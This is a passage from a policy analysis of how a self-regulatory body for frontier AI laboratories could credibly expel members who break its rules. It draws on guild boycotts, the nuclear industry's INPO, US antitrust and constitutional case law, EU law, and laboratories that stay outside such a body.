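| Lost fees | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Lost reports | 60 | 15 | 2 |
| Weaker certificate | 80 | 10 | 1 |
| Rival freed from the rules | 60 | 10 | 1 |
| Damaged contracts | 160 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | **380** | **50** | **5** |
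| Customers won | 150 | 20 | 15 |
| A rule that still deters (only if the laboratory is guilty) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Members who care only about money will expel a guilty laboratory if the two gains together exceed the cost, and an innocent one if its customers alone are worth more than the cost. They decide correctly about the medium laboratory in both cases, because expelling it costs $50 million and brings in $120 million if it is guilty but only $20 million if it is innocent. They keep the large laboratory even when it is guilty, because expelling it would bring in $250 million but cost $380 million. They expel the small one even when it is innocent, because its customers are worth $15 million and expelling it costs only $5 million.

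### Sparing the large and expelling the small

Both failures weaken the rule. If a large, patient laboratory expects the members to act on only 10 percent of proven breaches, the most it will spend on compliance falls from $64 million to $31 million a year. If a small laboratory faces a 20 percent chance of expulsion each year when it cheats and a 10 percent chance when it obeys, it will spend at most $32 million a year, because obeying protects it so little.

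Thomas argues that rivalry makes enforcement more likely, because every rule burdens some laboratories more than others and somebody will always benefit from enforcing it. He is right about the incentive, but it also gives laboratories a reason to exclude rivals that have broken no rules.

Among states, too, the countries that contribute most to a regime are the least likely to be outcast. Opinio Juris' *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* takes this observation from Hathaway and Shapiro and adds that these countries tend to be powerful in other ways. Powerful members also help decide who counts as part of the community. Early European jurists considered societies without a Western form of state and law uncivilized and therefore excludable. The largest AI laboratories might likewise define a responsible developer as one that works the way they do, with a large in-house safety staff, and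 then judge that small laboratories fall short.

Members can have good reason to resist this tendency. If they publicly pardon the industry's leader, every other laboratory will conclude that the rule will no longer be enforced. In the example, the members would expel the large laboratory if keeping the rule in force were worth more than $230 million a year to them.

A milder sanction can make members too willing to punish a laboratory instead of too reluctant. If the members withdrew only the large laboratory's certificate, they would keep its fees, reports and contracts, and it would still have to follow the rules. Their cost might fall to $80 million, but they could still win most of the $150 million in customers. They would then profit from punishing the laboratory even if it had done nothing wrong.

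A single investor or supplier might also bear most of the damage that an expulsion does to contracts, which would give that company a strong reason to vote against it. The planned Standards Authority has three founders, including Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic were accused, Google would be one of the two remaining founders, and it would be judging a company it had invested in.

### Why a boycott needs to bind its own members

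Even when the members agree to exclude a laboratory, one of them may quietly keep dealing with it. Medieval merchants had this problem when they boycotted a city. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses this problem to explain why merchants formed guilds.

A foreign merchant depended on the local ruler for protection, but the ruler could rob him or let a mob do it. In Boston, England, around 1241, English merchants dragged Flemish traders out of their lodgings, beat them and stole their goods. A merchant could respond by never coming back. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif's later version of the argument, shows why this threat fails in a busy port. Once trade has grown to its most profitable size, losing one merchant barely reduces its value, so a ruler who robs a few loses almost no future tolls.

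If all the merchants leave together, the ruler loses every toll. Suppose he charges a toll of t on each unit of trade and spends k of it on protection. With d again as the weight on next year's money, he will protect the merchants if

k ≤ (t − k) × d/(1 − d)

In a port with trade worth 100 marks a year, a ruler might collect 10 percent of that value in tolls, spend 5 percent on protecting merchants, and have a discount factor of d = 0.9. If he neglects protection, he saves 5 marks once but loses future income worth 45 marks to a lasting embargo, so he protects the merchants.

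But an embargo makes any merchant who breaks it more valuable to the ruler. When few others come, the ruler would lose more by losing that merchant's tolls, so he has good reason to treat him well, and the merchant can believe his promises. Suppose the port's trade is worth 100x(2 − x) marks a year, where x is the number of merchants as a share of the ideal number. The ruler can then credibly promise safety, one by one, to as many as 94 percent of the merchants. If all of those merchants accept, the embargo costs him less than a fifth of a mark instead of 45, so robbing merchants is profitable despite the embargo.

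The guilds therefore punished their own members. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a trade ban on another town could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants, and anyone who broke this exclusion paid a fine of five shillings. Guild members often had exclusive trading rights at home, so they had something valuable to lose.

German merchants took longer to reach this point because they came from many small towns. In 1280 they joined other foreign traders in leaving Bruges, which had been mistreating them. Bruges made peace two years later. It then respected the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but kept abusing the Germans, whose local association could not control merchants back home. In 1284 German towns stopped shipping food to Norway after Norwegians had plundered a German ship. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns shut its merchants out of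 all their trading stations abroad. When the German towns boycotted Bruges again in 1358, any town or merchant that disobeyed faced permanent exclusion. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the boycott, but Cologne refused, and in 1360 Bruges gave in.

von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of this theory. In their version of the model, guilds had to be able to limit their membership but did not need to punish members who broke an embargo. The cases of Bremen and Cologne show that German towns did use or threaten such punishment, which makes it likely that they thought they needed it. They can't prove that a boycott would have failed without it.

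The risk that members will secretly supply an excluded AI laboratory depends on the benefit. The body's staff issue the certificate, so no member can secretly give it back to an offender. But any member can forward a warning or rent out computing power, and the excluded laboratory will pay well for whatever the others refuse to supply. A charter that relies on withholding those benefits should make it a breach to supply them to an excluded laboratory.

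### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry has gone further than most in policing its own members. In December 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down earlier that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because its leaders had seen that one badly run plant could ruin them all. The public reaction to the accident kept the industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Devanney points out in a newsletter that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also tied the plants together financially by making them, in effect, one another's insurers.

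After the 2010 blowout, the oil spill commission reported that INPO's inspectors visited every site once every two years. A team of about 20, many of them on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at that meeting.

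Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that insures utilities against damage to their own plants, also charged less at sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would replace INPO's oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly consider ending coverage for any that tried.

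INPO can suspend a member, but only as a last resort. According to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026, INPO's chief executive first takes the problem to the member's chief executive and, if necessary, to its board. Every company licensed to run or build an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO without a break, so INPO appears never to have suspended one. INPO's other threat is the NRC, which can close a plant. If INPO learns that a plant has violated federal rules and the company has not reported it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

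Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant, shows how these pressures worked on a poor performer. INPO found declining performance there in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5, the worst grade, and in late 1986 a 4. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down on March 31, 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told company investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room.

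INPO gave the plant another 5 that autumn. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board that the operators' behavior was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the board to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29 and wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

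The oil spill commission credited INPO's warnings with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter gives a different account. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional, complained to management about the operators' conduct without success and then told the NRC. Pate's account is more reliable, since he wrote within a year of the events and had every reason to claim the credit for INPO but didn't. If he was right, INPO knew of serious problems for more than two years without closing the plant or suspending the utility. The oil spill commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for over a year after first receiving that grade.

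INPO's letter did put pressure on the company's leaders, once the regulator had closed the plant. It also avoided most of the losses in the table above, because replacing a company's managers does not deprive other members of its fees, reports or contracts. A governance body may likewise find it easier to demand changes in a large AI laboratory's leadership than to exclude the laboratory.

Since the 1980s American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns and have exposed their workers to less radiation. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants. Safety also saves nuclear companies money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too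 leniently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

### How much of this frontier AI shares

| Condition | American nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident can ruin the rest | Yes, as Three Mile Island showed | Possibly, but no disaster has tested it |
| Members compete for the same customers | Only in some areas | Almost everywhere |
| Inspectors can compare members easily | Yes, with few designs at fixed sites | Less so, with secret methods that change quickly |
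| Insurance depends on good standing | Yes | No, and the largest laboratories could pay their own claims |
| A regulator can shut a member down | Yes | Not under any American licensing law |

The difference in competition matters most for the decision to exclude. When Philadelphia Electric's plant closed, utilities in other regions could not take over its customers, so they had little to gain from a false accusation. A laboratory can start calling a rival's customers the day that rival loses its certificate. Laboratories may also have less to fear from one another's accidents than utilities did. A disaster could bring harsh new laws for all of them, as the nuclear companies feared, but a smaller accident might only send customers from one laboratory to another.

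Even in the nuclear industry, not all companies see their interests as shared. Camacho reported that only one of nine start-ups in a federal program to build new kinds of reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later.

The oil industry may be a closer comparison for AI. The oil spill commission thought oil companies could copy INPO only in part, because they used more varied technology and feared inspections would reveal their secrets. It also warned against giving a role like INPO's to the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet. INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power, and an AI body should probably not lobby for its industry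 either, since a body that lobbies for its largest members will find it awkward to announce that one of them is unsafe.

### Binding the body in advance

Members can agree on a punishment most easily before they know which of them will face it. A charter could therefore make some sanctions automatic. For example, staff could withdraw a laboratory's certificate without a members' vote as soon as a panel finds that it skipped a test. If this raised the chance of punishment after a proven breach from 40 to 90 percent, the patient laboratory's limit would rise from $64 million to $80 million a year, and the impatient one's from $17 million to $31 million.

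An automatic rule also stops members from leaving enforcement to one another. The UN Security Council obliged every member state to impose sanctions on Libya, which was suspected of a role in bombing two airliners. Libya eventually surrendered the suspects. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that sanctions by only the countries most directly affected would probably have had little effect.

Members who want to spare an offender will then try to influence the panel or change the charter. To protect the panel, the group needs independent people to appoint it. The group could prevent members from using charter changes to spare an offender by agreeing that any amendment takes effect only after a year and never applies to a breach that has already happened.

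Thomas proposes that independent governors outnumber those from the industry by two or three. With seven independents and five industry governors, one independent who sides with the industry produces a tie, while with eight and five it takes two to block an expulsion. The laboratories would elect their governors jointly instead of each having a seat, and all governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Because Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, each new one would need the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the sitting independents. The laboratories could use this rule to reject anyone likely to expel one of them, so it would be safer to keep industry governors out of disciplinary votes.

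Independent governors will still hesitate to expel an offender that pays for their staff. Suppose a body has a budget of $110 million a year, about the same as INPO's, and its largest member pays 40 percent. If that member can stop paying when it likes, expelling it means finding $44 million elsewhere or laying people off. The members could pay three years' dues into a trust in advance, which would give the body time to adjust. They could also create an endowment. About $2.8 billion, which OpenAI takes in about every 20 days, would cover the budget at a return of 4 percent a year.

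Thomas would instead impose a levy on companies that provide computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. No laboratory could withhold its share by quitting. But Google and Microsoft are large providers of computing power with close ties to laboratories, so they might still influence the budget unless the law made payment compulsory and gave them no say in the rate.

A supervisor can give members a reason to expel an offender they would rather pardon. In the example, members lose $130 million a year by expelling the guilty large laboratory. If they expect a government agency to expel it anyway, a pardon saves them much less. If the chance that the agency will step in is 80 percent, the threatened penalty for failing to act would need to be only about $33 million. If the chance is 50 percent, the penalty would need to be $130 million. The supervising agency in Thomas's plan could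 both step in and penalize the body.

The planned Standards Authority would have no such supervisor, and even an existing supervisor can reduce its oversight. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, has defended a plan to reduce inspections of nuclear plants by citing the industry's strong safety culture, according to Camacho. He may be right that the plants are well run, but at Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings changed little until the NRC closed the plant.

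## What competition and constitutional law allow

The law may not let members expel an offender. A laboratory that expects a court to order its reinstatement has little reason to fear expulsion, and members who expect to pay damages may never vote for it. In the United States, a private governance body's main legal problem is competition law, which limits what rivals may agree to do to another company. A body with official powers faces constitutional limits on how much government power Congress can give to private organizations.

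### What a lawsuit could cost the members

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". An expelled laboratory that wins a suit under it can collect three times what it lost. In the earlier example, the other members gained $70 million a year by expelling a guilty medium-sized laboratory. Suppose expulsion costs this laboratory $300 million a year in profit and the members see a 10 percent chance of losing the suit. They should then expect to pay $90 million in damages for each year of expulsion, which is more than they gain, so they will pardon the laboratory. If the law limited damages to the actual loss, they would expect to pay only $30 million a year and would still expel it.

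Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, concludes that most joint safety work, such as sharing incident reports, would probably survive the rule of reason, though fear of a lawsuit may deter laboratories anyway. Expulsion is riskier because it targets a competitor. A group boycott can fall under either rule, and four Supreme Court cases show roughly when each applies.

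### Four boycotts before the Supreme Court

In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of dress manufacturers, tried to stop other firms from copying its members' designs. Members refused to sell to shops that also sold copies. The guild sent shoppers to check the shops, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined any member that supplied a blacklisted shop. In 1941 the US Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott. It called the guild an "extra-governmental agency" and refused to consider whether the boycott was a reasonable response to copying, because competitors had no right to jointly punish copying even if it was unlawful.

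A strict charter for AI laboratories would look a lot like the guild's rules. The guild had inspectors, a tribunal and penalties for members that kept supplying an offender, all of which make exclusion more effective.

The Associated Press, a news cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers, forbade its members to give their news to outsiders. It could easily admit a newspaper that competed with no member, but an applicant that did compete with one generally needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay a large fee, more than $1 million in New York. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down these rules. Outsiders could buy news from other agencies, but the Court held that a boycott can be illegal even if its victims can stay in business. The cooperative could keep choosing its members, as long as it ignored whether an applicant competed with one of them.

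Harold Silver, a securities broker in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the exchange told its members to cut the lines, and it would not tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1963, saying that the boycott would have been illegal per se if the exchange had been an ordinary business group. Because a federal statute required the exchange to police its members, the Court was willing to excuse some boycotts needed for that purpose. It did not excuse this one because the exchange had given Silver no notice, reasons or chance to reply.

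The most helpful case for a governance body is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest jointly owned a wholesaler and shared its profits. They expelled one shop without a hearing, and it sued. The Court held that such an expulsion is illegal per se only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something that firms need in order to compete. The expelled shop lost its share of the profits but could still buy from the wholesaler at the same prices as members. The lack of a hearing did not decide the case, because no statute had made the cooperative a regulator.

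### Three laboratories expel a fourth

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic open their planned Standards Authority and admit a fourth laboratory, which sues after they expel it for releasing a model without a required test.

A court would probably first ask whether the three founders have market power. They would struggle to deny having any, because they make the strongest public models, but they could point to competition from Meta and cheaper Chinese models.

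The court would also ask whether the fourth laboratory needs what it has lost, so the sanctions that would hurt it most are the hardest to defend. The laboratory can replace most shared warnings, but not a certificate that every large bank requires. If Google also stopped renting it computers, it might be unable to run its models.

The founders would then need a plausible justification, and "safety" may not be enough. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks that courts might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the laboratories. The founders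 would do better to argue that the certificate helps competition by showing customers which models the body has tested, and that it would mislead customers if laboratories could keep it after skipping the tests.

Fair procedure would also help. If the founders gave the laboratory the evidence and let an independent panel decide, a judge would have less reason to suspect that they excluded it to take its customers. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* suggests, however, that a purely private body can win an antitrust case without having held a hearing.

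The cases suggest roughly these risks for different sanctions:

| Action against the fourth laboratory | Closest case | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| The body stops sending it warnings | *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* | Low, if it can get similar information elsewhere |
| The body withdraws its certificate after a hearing | *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* | Moderate, and higher if large customers insist on the certificate |
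| The body rejects its new application because it competes with a founder | *Associated Press* | High |
| The body withdraws accreditation from auditors that work for it | *Fashion Originators' Guild* | High |
| The members agree not to rent it computers | *Radiant Burners* | High |

In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had refused its seal of approval to a gas burner, and that gas companies in the association had then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. AI laboratories could risk a similar suit if they combined a seal of approval with an agreement to cut off supplies. Google could usually decide on its own to stop renting computers to a careless customer, since Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements.

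### The "cartel" charge

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, described the leading laboratories as "a cartel by any other name" on September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write the rules and decide how fast the technology advances.

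In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. An AI body that accredited a few auditors on vague criteria could repeat this mistake.

Gomez has an obvious commercial interest, since Cohere is smaller than the companies he criticizes. But his worry about a rule that rivals design around their own models is reasonable, because Cohere sells to banks, telephone companies and defense ministries, the kind of customers most likely to ask for a safety certificate.

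Two days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, gave the laboratories' main answer. He said that competition law already lets airlines share sensitive safety information and that he did not expect the laboratories to need a waiver, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Under President Obama, the government had also said that companies could share information to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies, including itself (Fortune, 2026).

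Lehane's answer is convincing about shared warnings, but Gomez's complaint was mostly about who writes the rules. Sharing accident reports does not give airlines the power to ground a competitor. The laboratories could better address his complaint by writing the Standards Authority's charter to admit any developer that meets published criteria and to give independent members a majority.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want treble damages and an order for the companies to stop, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation,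 according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The consumers have no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's call for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as an offer, and OpenAI's public response as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's view that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. This may not be enough, because companies can say similar things in public without agreeing to anything.

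The suit concerns a slowdown, not exclusion, but a charter with an expulsion clause would give future plaintiffs the written agreement that these consumers lack. Felstead similarly argues that the commitments, verification and penalties needed to make a joint pause in development work would also prove that the laboratories had an agreement.

### Ways to protect a private body

Congress could exempt safety cooperation from competition law. In 2015 it exempted the exchange of information about cyberattacks between companies, and Felstead recommends a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which contains antitrust exemptions for AI laboratories. But an exemption for exchanging information would not protect laboratories that agreed to stop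 dealing with an offender unless Congress explicitly included exclusion.

The administration has shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because this could shield them from new competitors. Officials have also dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

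Section 708 of the **Defense Production Act** already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to help with national defense. It also gives those companies a defense against antitrust suits over what they do to carry out the agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Thomas proposes using Section 708 to set up an early version of his SRO before Congress acts.

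If the approved agreement specified when members would expel an offender, the defense would probably cover the expulsion. But the attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in September that he did not want to prejudge an exemption. The government can also end an agreement it has approved, so a laboratory with allies in the White House might escape punishment. And because the agreement is voluntary, it cannot bind a company that refuses to sign.

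**Existing law on standards bodies** gives less protection but is available now. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to organizations that develop standards and to many joint research ventures. An organization that notifies the government in time also pays only actual damages if it loses. In the earlier example, this would reduce the expected cost from $90 million to $30 million a year.

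The statute has three gaps that matter for exclusion. It protects only standards bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal, and a body run by three laboratories might not qualify. It protects the body but not the companies taking part, so an expelled laboratory could sue Google, OpenAI and Anthropic directly. If the three companies called the body a research venture instead, the protection would not cover agreements that restrict how a member markets or supplies its products, which might include a rule that kept an untested model off the market.

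The laboratories could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favorable letter would be reassuring, but the department could later change its position, and the letter would not stop an expelled laboratory from suing. In December 2024, the department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into new ones.

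Most of the antitrust specialists polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but welcomed official guidance. One thought that a standards organization might be able to address safety under current law. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the laboratories have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. They are probably right that current law leaves room to cooperate on tests and warnings. Expelling a competitor is a harder case, and the debate has mostly been about slowing AI development.

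State governments can protect private regulators from federal competition law too, but only if the state has a clear policy of limiting competition and its officials actively supervise the regulator. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015, the Supreme Court refused to protect the board because no state official had supervised that decision.

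### Government power in private hands

Congress could avoid most of these problems by making an AI body's rules binding, as it did with FINRA's. A laboratory that obeys a legal command is not conspiring with its rivals. But the body would then be using government power, so the private nondelegation doctrine would apply. Under this doctrine, a private organization can help a federal agency regulate only if it remains subordinate to the agency.

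The doctrine goes back to two Supreme Court cases about the coal industry. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the larger producers and the miners set working hours and wages for the whole industry. In 1940 it upheld a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

A more recent example is horse racing. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private racing authority because the FTC could not rewrite the authority's rules, and Congress soon gave the FTC that power. Thomas would likewise let a federal supervisor approve and edit an AI body's rules. The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly, because the same constitutional problem would arise if only the private body could enforce them.

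In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a case about expulsion. A FINRA panel had found that Alpine, a Utah brokerage, had charged customers improper fees, and had ordered it to stop. FINRA later accused Alpine of violating that order and began a fast procedure to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

The court held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that this was unconstitutional. Expulsion would put the firm out of business, and a victory at the SEC might come too late to save it. In practice, a private organization would have decided who could work in a regulated industry. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the deadline to request a review had passed. It did not stop FINRA from holding its hearing. In this preliminary ruling,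 the court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional.

Waiting for a government review weakens the threat of expulsion, because a laboratory can keep its membership while it goes on breaking the rule. In the earlier example, a year-long review lowers the most that the patient laboratory would spend on compliance from $64 million to about $58 million a year. For the impatient laboratory, the maximum falls from $17 million to about $8 million a year. Faster reviews would therefore matter most for laboratories that expect the race to end soon.

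Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law examines the constitutional question in *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026). According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he sees a serious case for relying on private experts. The government knows less about AI than the laboratories do, and its procedures are slow. Other countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than the US government. But he calls the argument incomplete, because earlier attempts at audited self-regulation have repeatedly failed in similar ways and run into constitutional barriers that supporters may not fully acknowledge.

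The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, goes much further. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, so Congress can't copy it for AI. He relies on the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must choose its officers. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but they weren't appointed as the clause requires.

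Accepting Morgan's argument would shut down an institution that has operated for decades, so judges may be reluctant to do it. Still, Congress could largely meet his objection by letting the supervising agency appoint the body's board. Since 2002, the SEC has appointed the members of the board that oversees company auditors. The Supreme Court accepted that method of appointment in 2010 but struck down limits on removing the members. Thomas wants a private board partly because the president could not fire its members, so an agency-appointed board would lose one of the main advantages of his plan.

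### The position in Europe

EU competition law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, the maximum fine would be about $5 billion. Under its guidelines, the Commission is fairly lenient toward voluntary standards that anyone can help write.

Courts scrutinize exclusion more closely. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against the International Skating Union, which had threatened to ban skaters, in some cases for life, if they entered competitions it had not approved. The court objected that the union had no clear and objective criteria for granting approval. A European governance body would therefore need published grounds for expulsion and a real right of appeal. A 1958 judgment also prevents EU institutions from delegating wide discretion to private bodies. This limit hardly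 matters under the AI Act, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

### Designs that satisfy both kinds of law

A private body risks violating competition law because its members are rivals acting together. Congress can remove that risk by giving the body official power, but the arrangement must then satisfy the Constitution. There are at least three ways to deal with both problems.

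The body could withdraw only its own certificate and services. It would admit any laboratory that met published criteria, let an independent panel judge breaches, and leave customers and suppliers to decide whether to keep dealing with an offender. Each laboratory could sign a separate contract with the body so that the arrangement looked less like a pact among rivals, though a court could still find that it was one. The body would have no government power, so the constitutional limits would not apply. The planned Standards Authority could adopt this design without Congress, but it could not safely punish members that kept supplying the offender.

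For stronger sanctions, Congress could create a supervised SRO with an express exemption from competition law. A federal agency would approve the SRO's rules and could change them, and an expulsion would take effect only after the agency reviewed it. If a model was too dangerous to leave in use until the review was finished, the agency could suspend it under its own authority. Having the agency appoint the SRO's board would also deal with the Washington Legal Foundation's objection, but it would give the president more control.

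The safest design legally is to let the private body test models and report breaches while the agency makes every decision to exclude, as the Cato Institute has suggested for exclusion from the market. This avoids having rivals shut out a competitor or giving a private organization the final power. But enforcement would depend on the agency's willingness to act, so a laboratory that expected a sympathetic administration would have less to fear.

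A Defense Production Act agreement falls between the first and second designs. It would protect the members from antitrust suits without giving the body power over anyone who had not signed, so it should raise fewer constitutional problems than a compulsory SRO. Combined with the condition on federal purchases that Thomas suggested, it would probably give the laboratories the strongest sanctions available without Congress, but both depend on the president.

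## Laboratories that stay outside

Even a lawful expulsion achieves little if the laboratory can manage without the body. Suppose membership is worth $100 million a year to a laboratory, and a security firm, a private tester and an insurer start offering substitutes worth $70 million. Expulsion would then take away only $30 million. If the chances of detection and expulsion stay the same, the most the patient laboratory would spend on compliance falls from $64 million a year to about $19 million. Perfect enforcement would raise that only to $27 million.

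A laboratory with a good outside option also has no need to join and cheat, because it can simply refuse to join.

### Four kinds of outsider

A domestic laboratory that refuses to join, as Meta refused to sign the European code, saves the cost of compliance and can release a model as soon as it is ready. It can still read any standards the members publish, and it also benefits when their precautions make a disaster less likely. But it gives up the certificate, the confidential warnings and its vote. Legislators can regulate it more easily than any other outsider because its offices and bank accounts are within the courts' jurisdiction. Congress could make membership compulsory, as it did for securities brokers.

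A laboratory that leaves to found a rival body can also replace the certificate. It writes rules that suit it, and if customers can't tell the two seals apart, it loses little except the old body's warnings. The American timber industry did something similar. Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993 to certify well-managed forests, and the industry's main association started its own program the next year. Buyers have had competing labels ever since. The industry's program later added outside audits, so competition between bodies does not always lower standards. But customers have little reason to trust a seal that a company awards to itself, so a departing AI laboratory would have to persuade others to leave with it.

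Some foreign laboratories may never have wanted the body's benefits. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, can sell in China without an American certificate, and an American body would be unlikely to send it confidential reports on weaknesses in American models. By staying out, Moonshot avoids rules that its competitors wrote. It could still lose foreign customers and imported chips, but only a government could cut those off.

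People who run an open-weight model have no membership to lose. A hospital that downloads one can keep its patients' data on its own computers, and no government can switch the model off the way Fable 5 was switched off for its users. But the hospital gives up the developer's support and any safeguards that a hosted service would add. A criminal who downloads the same model benefits from the missing safeguards. Expelling the developer afterward affects neither of them, because they keep their copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" when a model has dangerous capabilities.

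### Strict rules or wide membership

A body can keep more laboratories as members by setting less demanding rules. Suppose each of five laboratories would add 2 percentage points a year to the chance of a disaster if it followed no rules. When all five belong to the body, membership is worth $110 million, $100 million, $90 million, $80 million and $50 million a year to them. Each departure lowers these values by $10 million, because fewer customers can insist on the certificate. A laboratory stays if membership is worth more to it than it costs to follow the rule.

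| Rule | Yearly cost to each member | Members that stay | Risk from each member | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $40 million | 5 | 1 point | 5 points |
| Strict | $65 million | 4 | 0.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Very strict | $75 million | 0 | – | 10 points |

The strict rule drives out the fifth laboratory, which goes back to adding 2 points of risk. The total still falls because the other four become much safer, but this result is fragile. If the strict rule lowered each member's risk only to 0.8 points, the total would be 5.2 and the basic rule would be better. The basic rule would also be better if the fifth laboratory won customers from its slower rivals and its risk rose to 3 points, for a total of 5.4.

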